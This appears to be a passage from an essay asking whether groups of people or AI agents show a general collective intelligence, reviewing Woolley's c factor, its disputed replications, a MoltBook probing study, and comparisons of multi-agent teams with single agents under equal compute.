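If five tests are unrelated (r = 0), the first factor still explains 20% of the variation, because each test contributes a fifth of it. With a modest correlation of 0.28 between the tests, the first factor explains 42%. So a first factor that explains about 40% of the variation in five tests is evidence that they have something in common, but weaker evidence than the percentage makes it seem.

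A general factor also describes how people differ from one another, not how capable any of them is. In a class of seven-year-olds, the same few children may come top in reading, arithmetic and drawing. The class's scores would then yield a general factor, although none of the children could do an adult's job.

### Three people and a brick

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups to look for such a factor. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, the groups thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text against the clock. Woolley and colleagues chose these tasks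 because they require different kinds of cooperation. Brainstorming, for example, benefits from many separate ideas, while planning a shopping trip with one shared car requires compromise.

The groups' scores on the five tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, and the first factor explained 43% of the variation. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, it explained 44%. Woolley and colleagues called this factor the collective intelligence factor, or *c*.

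The factor also predicted results on tasks outside the set. Groups with a higher c did better at checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52) and, in the second study, at designing a building under strict rules (0.28). So c accounted for about 27% of the variation in groups' checkers results (0.52 squared) and 8% in the building task (0.28 squared).

A group's c correlated only weakly with its members' intelligence. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) gives the correlation as 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups had a higher c if their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Groups with more women also did better, which Woolley and colleagues attributed to women's higher average scores on the eyes test.

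The original team found the factor, c, again in a later paper, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*. It explained 49% of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41% among groups that communicated only by text. If Woolley and colleagues are right about c, choosing intelligent members does not reliably produce an intelligent group.

### Do the members explain it?

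Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 106 groups in Britain and India in three studies published in 2017. They also found that groups good at one task tended to be good at the others, but the members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They argue that c is mostly an indirect measure of individual intelligence.

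The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed six earlier samples and rejected even the claim that one factor explains much of the performance on a wide range of group tasks. For example, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that in Woolley's first study, visual puzzles had a loading of 0.73 and typing 0.69, but brainstorming had only 0.32. The factor therefore explained about half of the differences in puzzle solving and a tenth of those in brainstorming.

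The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement about members' IQ. Bates and Gupta used tasks close to those in IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters. If one member can solve such a puzzle, the group needs only to recognize the answer and write it down. In shared typing, a brilliant member can't just tell the others the answer, and people who overwrite one another's lines lose points.

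Rowe, Hattie and Hester also pooled the studies that compared c with performance on a separate task. Across eight samples with 857 groups, the average correlation was 0.26. In the five samples that measured members' IQ, with 366 groups, the correlation between average IQ and performance was only 0.06. This difference seems to favor c, but the IQ estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of −0.08 to 0.20. Earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more kinds of teams, found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, about the same as the correlation for c.

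In this review, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. The independent studies used different tasks and were often small, so the difference doesn't prove that either side made a mistake. About 80% of all the studies had too few groups to detect the relevant correlations reliably.

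Woolley's team replied with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the first factor explained 44% of the variation, almost exactly as in 2010. This makes it very unlikely that the original correlations, from 40 groups, were a fluke. But Rowe and colleagues object that the 22 studies were all the team's own, that only about half had been published, and that they all used the same set of online tests. The pooled analysis therefore can't show whether the factor would appear with other tasks and other researchers.

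*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* also finds a larger role for members' individual skill than the first paper did. Individual skill is the second-best predictor of c, behind how well the group collaborates and ahead of the group's composition.

In the newest replication, published in 2024, Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups at an Australian university and found that two factors fit the results better than one. The two factors resemble a distinction psychologists make for individuals, between accumulated knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. However, the students took part in 2016, and the 2021 review had apparently already counted the same 29 groups from Rowe's doctoral thesis. With so few groups, the better fit for two factors is also weak evidence against a single factor.

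Small groups probably differ fairly consistently in performance, at least on well-structured tasks, but nobody knows how much of this is due to their individual members. Even on the most favorable reading, the evidence falls well short of showing general ability in the sense that matters for AGI. A correlation between tasks can show which groups are better than others, but not whether any group beats its best member or meets a standard across most cognitive work. Every group also consisted of generally intelligent people, as the East India Company did, so the studies can't show whether members with narrow abilities can form a group with general ability.

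### Unanswered posts on MoltBook

AI agents make it possible to study much larger groups. Li and colleagues tested MoltBook, a social network where more than two million agents write posts and comment on one another's. Some supporters of including groups in definitions of general intelligence had cited MoltBook as an early sign that agents organize themselves when they have somewhere to meet, though they conceded that it proved little.

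To test what these agents could do together, Li and colleagues added their own agents, disguised as ordinary users. Each disguised agent posted a task with a known answer and took no part in the discussion that followed.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. A correct answer appeared in the comments for four of them (0.19%), and the discussion as a whole reached the correct answer for three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Agents on MoltBook commonly run on these two models.

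The gap is so large because 98.4% of the questions received no comments at all. For the 35 that did, the discussions produced three correct answers, while GPT-5.2 produced five and Claude seven. These differences are too small to show that discussion makes agents worse. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions in another part of the study, it got three right. They also gave the discussions to nine models as hints, after removing comments that contained answers. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse.

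For the easier tasks, a probing agent asked for the answer to a grade-school arithmetic problem in each of 103 posts, and other probing agents supplied the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, the first agent might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, and the others would give her games per year and points per game. Ninety-three of these posts received no comments from agents outside the probing group. But outside agents attempted a solution in 12 comments, and 11 were correct, so they could combine information from several others when they tried.

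In the last task, which was counting, a probing agent posted a number and a rule, such as "add two", and the next agent only had to write the next number. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 replies continued the sequence correctly.

These results refute the idea that a large enough crowd of capable agents will automatically become more capable than its members. They are much weaker evidence about what such a crowd could do if its members tried to work together. Nobody had given MoltBook's agents a reason to answer, and most people on a human social network would ignore a stranger who asked them to count. To learn whether agents can achieve more together, researchers have to study agents whose job is to cooperate.

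### Six kinds of work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an **independent** team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results together.
- In a **centralized** team, an orchestrator divides the work, checks it and combines it.
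- In a **decentralized** team, all the agents discuss the problem with one another.
- A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator, but its members can also talk among themselves.

With different models and six sets of tasks, this made 260 configurations. The table shows average success rates and percentage changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
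|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70% |

Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory filings while a second follows the news and a third examines a company's operations. None has to wait for the others, and an orchestrator can combine what they find. In Minecraft planning, each step depends on the last. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in the right places and crafted the wall. A centralized team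 assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, which was the only one of the three tasks that was necessary.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. When one agent already does well, a team has less to add but still needs as much coordination. The table shows exceptions to this tendency. Discussion helped a little with office tasks, even though the single agent scored well above 45%, and most teams did worse than the single agent at command-line work, even though it scored well below 45%. The full statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in new configurations.

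The study covers six very different kinds of work, so its results also bear on generality. Averaged over all six, single agents succeeded about 45.5% of the time and centralized teams about 44%. The geometric mean, which penalizes uneven performance, was about 44% for single agents and 41% for centralized teams. Centralized teams did far better than single agents at finance and far worse at planning, so organizing agents this way made them more specialized rather than more general.

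A system that always used the best arrangement for the job, including a single agent when that was best, would have averaged about 51%. That figure is too optimistic because it assumes choosing the arrangement after seeing the results. Still, Kim and colleagues could predict the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, so an orchestrator might learn to choose it. Knowing when to leave a job to one agent may be an important part of a group's general ability.

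### Teams that simply spend more

A team may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computing. Kim and colleagues limited teams and single agents to the same total number of steps, but they report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) for the same performance. Some of the teams' gain in finance may therefore have come from extra computing.

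Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to find out how much of the reported advantage of teams remains under a fairer comparison. In one study, a single agent's answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated the question were correct 71.5% of the time, but a majority vote over the answers they gave before the debate was correct 74.7% of the time. The team's advantage came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

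Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than a single agent that could also sample several answers or had the same budget. The single agent did better in eight of the nine studies.

A simple model in the same paper explains how a debate can hurt. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a fraction p of the agents are right at the start, one round changes that fraction by

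$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b$$

The debate therefore helps only if p is below a / (a + b). Suppose agents correct 30% of wrong answers but abandon 10% of right ones. The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain six percentage points, while agents that start at 90% lose six, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one. The model is simplified, since real agents' willingness to switch presumably depends on how many others disagree, but it shows why more accurate agents can benefit less from debate.

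Debate is also expensive, because every agent has to read what the others wrote. If K agents debate for T rounds, and r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the agent writes rather than reads, the cost equals that of

$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

separate answers. Five agents that debate for two rounds, with r at one half, cost as much as 20 separate answers. A fair opponent for this team is one agent with 20 attempts and a vote.

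Other recent comparisons mostly agree. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require several connected steps. The single agents matched or beat the teams in three families of models. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a single agent and a team the same number of calls to the model and used an automated search to improve both. The team scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference well within the range expected by chance. When the team got two to three times as much computing, it only tied with the single agent.

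These results have a theoretical explanation. If all the agents receive the same material, their messages can't add any information about the answer that wasn't already in it. Discussion may still help them process the material, but thinking alone for longer may also help. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the material, as might happen with a very long document.

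Teams have a clearer opportunity to outperform their individual members when each member knows something different. Suppose three agents each see one card, red or black, and have to say whether the number of red cards is odd. They can be sure of the answer only by combining what all three see, because any two cards give no information about it. Members of a ship's navigation team similarly have different pieces of information that they need to combine.

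Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this too, with a puzzle that gave different evidence to different agents. Agents that debated beat a cheaper set of agents that didn't communicate, but they did worse than a placebo condition with mismatched content and worse than random guessing among the four choices. The experiment used one openly available model, so a better model might succeed. It does show that splitting up the evidence gives a team an opportunity but doesn't ensure that the team can use it.

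### Would a more diverse team do better?

One reply is that these experiments tested the wrong kind of team. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries will come from agents that think in different ways, not from a single superintelligent one. Different agents search different parts of a problem, and one may be able to continue where another gets stuck. A diverse group is also slower to settle on an early favorite. One of their examples is ulcer research, where a few dissenters kept the bacterial theory alive. A group can also include both cautious and reckless members, while one researcher would find it hard to be both at once.

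They support this with mathematical results, including a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. They also point out that popular benchmarks score single models, which gives companies little reason to build diverse teams.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat the experiments above as conclusive. A debate among five copies of one model is a poor imitation of a scientific field, and no exam question takes years to answer. But the argument concerns difficult discoveries more than general ability, and it is a prediction about teams that researchers have barely tested. Its historical examples again consist of people who were already generally intelligent. A single model can also take different approaches when asked, so a fair test would have to compare the diverse team with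 one agent told to try the same variety of approaches.

### What supporters said would prove them wrong

Some people who would include groups in definitions of general intelligence think a distributed AGI may already exist, and they have listed findings that would count against their view. One is a coordination ceiling, where teams of agents stop improving well short of general intelligence even as the teams grow. Their test is whether agents can complete projects that take several weeks, cross several domains and require them to find and adopt new tools.

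Experiments have found some limits to the benefits of adding agents. Kim and colleagues found that coordination often stops helping once a single agent is good enough. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, and that larger teams used more. But Kim's teams had at most four agents, and the second result is about token use, not what a team can do. Neither study included a project that took weeks. The evidence shows that adding agents often isn't worthwhile, but it doesn't rule out that some arrangement of agents could be general.

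The condition also has no deadline. If teams fail at month-long projects this year, a supporter can say that the teams are still improving. To make the claim testable, its supporters would have to state how large a team must fail, at which tasks and by what date.

They would also give up the claim if agents needed constant human intervention, meaning approval for every significant decision or a correction more than once per hour of work. The benchmarks can't settle whether agents need this much help, because researchers let them finish each task unaided but chose the team's structure beforehand. MoltBook provides better evidence about how agents behave without that initial structure, since nobody there assigned roles or made them cooperate, and they mostly didn't cooperate. The gains in finance appeared in teams that people had designed.

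The limit of one correction per hour is also generous, since people could step in 80 times during an 80-hour project without exceeding it. Even one correction might supply the idea the whole project depended on, so counting corrections has the same weakness as judging people's contribution by the size of their tasks.

The supporters also said their case would weaken if platforms such as MoltBook never developed beyond simple messaging. The evidence so far is clearly against them. Li and colleagues found that discussions across the platform rarely went beyond a single round of replies, even under the most popular posts, which attracted more agents but not longer conversations. That was the situation in April 2026, and it could change if agents had something to gain from working together.

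### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers have shown that a team can do much better than one agent at some divisible tasks, but not that a team has general ability that its members lack. An experiment could test this directly, and AI agents are better suited to it than people. Someone who has solved a puzzle alone will remember it when the group tries it, which is one reason psychologists use members' IQ scores to estimate how they would have done alone. One copy of an AI agent can take the test alone while a fresh copy takes it with the team.

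The experiment would need four parts:

1. Researchers build many teams with different members and structures, and fix each team's setup before it sees any tasks. Nobody helps during the tests.
2. Every team attempts tasks from most areas of cognitive work. Some are long projects that cross domains and require unfamiliar tools, and in some each member starts with different evidence.
3. Each member attempts everything alone, with all the evidence and the whole team's budget.
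4. The same members also work without reading one another's messages, and a fixed rule combines their answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule in the fourth part can be a majority vote. A vote doesn't work for a report or a computer program, so for those Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends calling the model once more to read all the separate attempts and produce one answer.

Suppose a team matches the median adult in nearly every area, but no member does so alone and the same members fail when they cannot communicate. This would be strong evidence of a general ability that depends on the members working together, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts. If one member does just as well when given the team's whole budget, that member is a general agent and the others are not essential. If the team succeeds only on work that divides neatly, its abilities are uneven in the same way as those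 of the teams in Kim's study.

With enough teams, researchers could also look for a machine version of c. They would subtract what each team's members achieved alone from the team's score and check whether the remaining differences carried over from one kind of task to another. If they did, a team that exceeded expectations in law would also tend to exceed them in chemistry and music. Because the members would have taken the same tests themselves, Woolley's critics could no longer object that an IQ test is a poor measure of the members' contribution.

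The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as equal resources. Agents working in parallel may finish in an hour what takes one agent a day, but use three times as many tokens. A team could therefore outperform a single agent under a time limit but do worse under a token limit. For navigating a ship near land, the time limit would be fairer, because a position calculated too late is useless.
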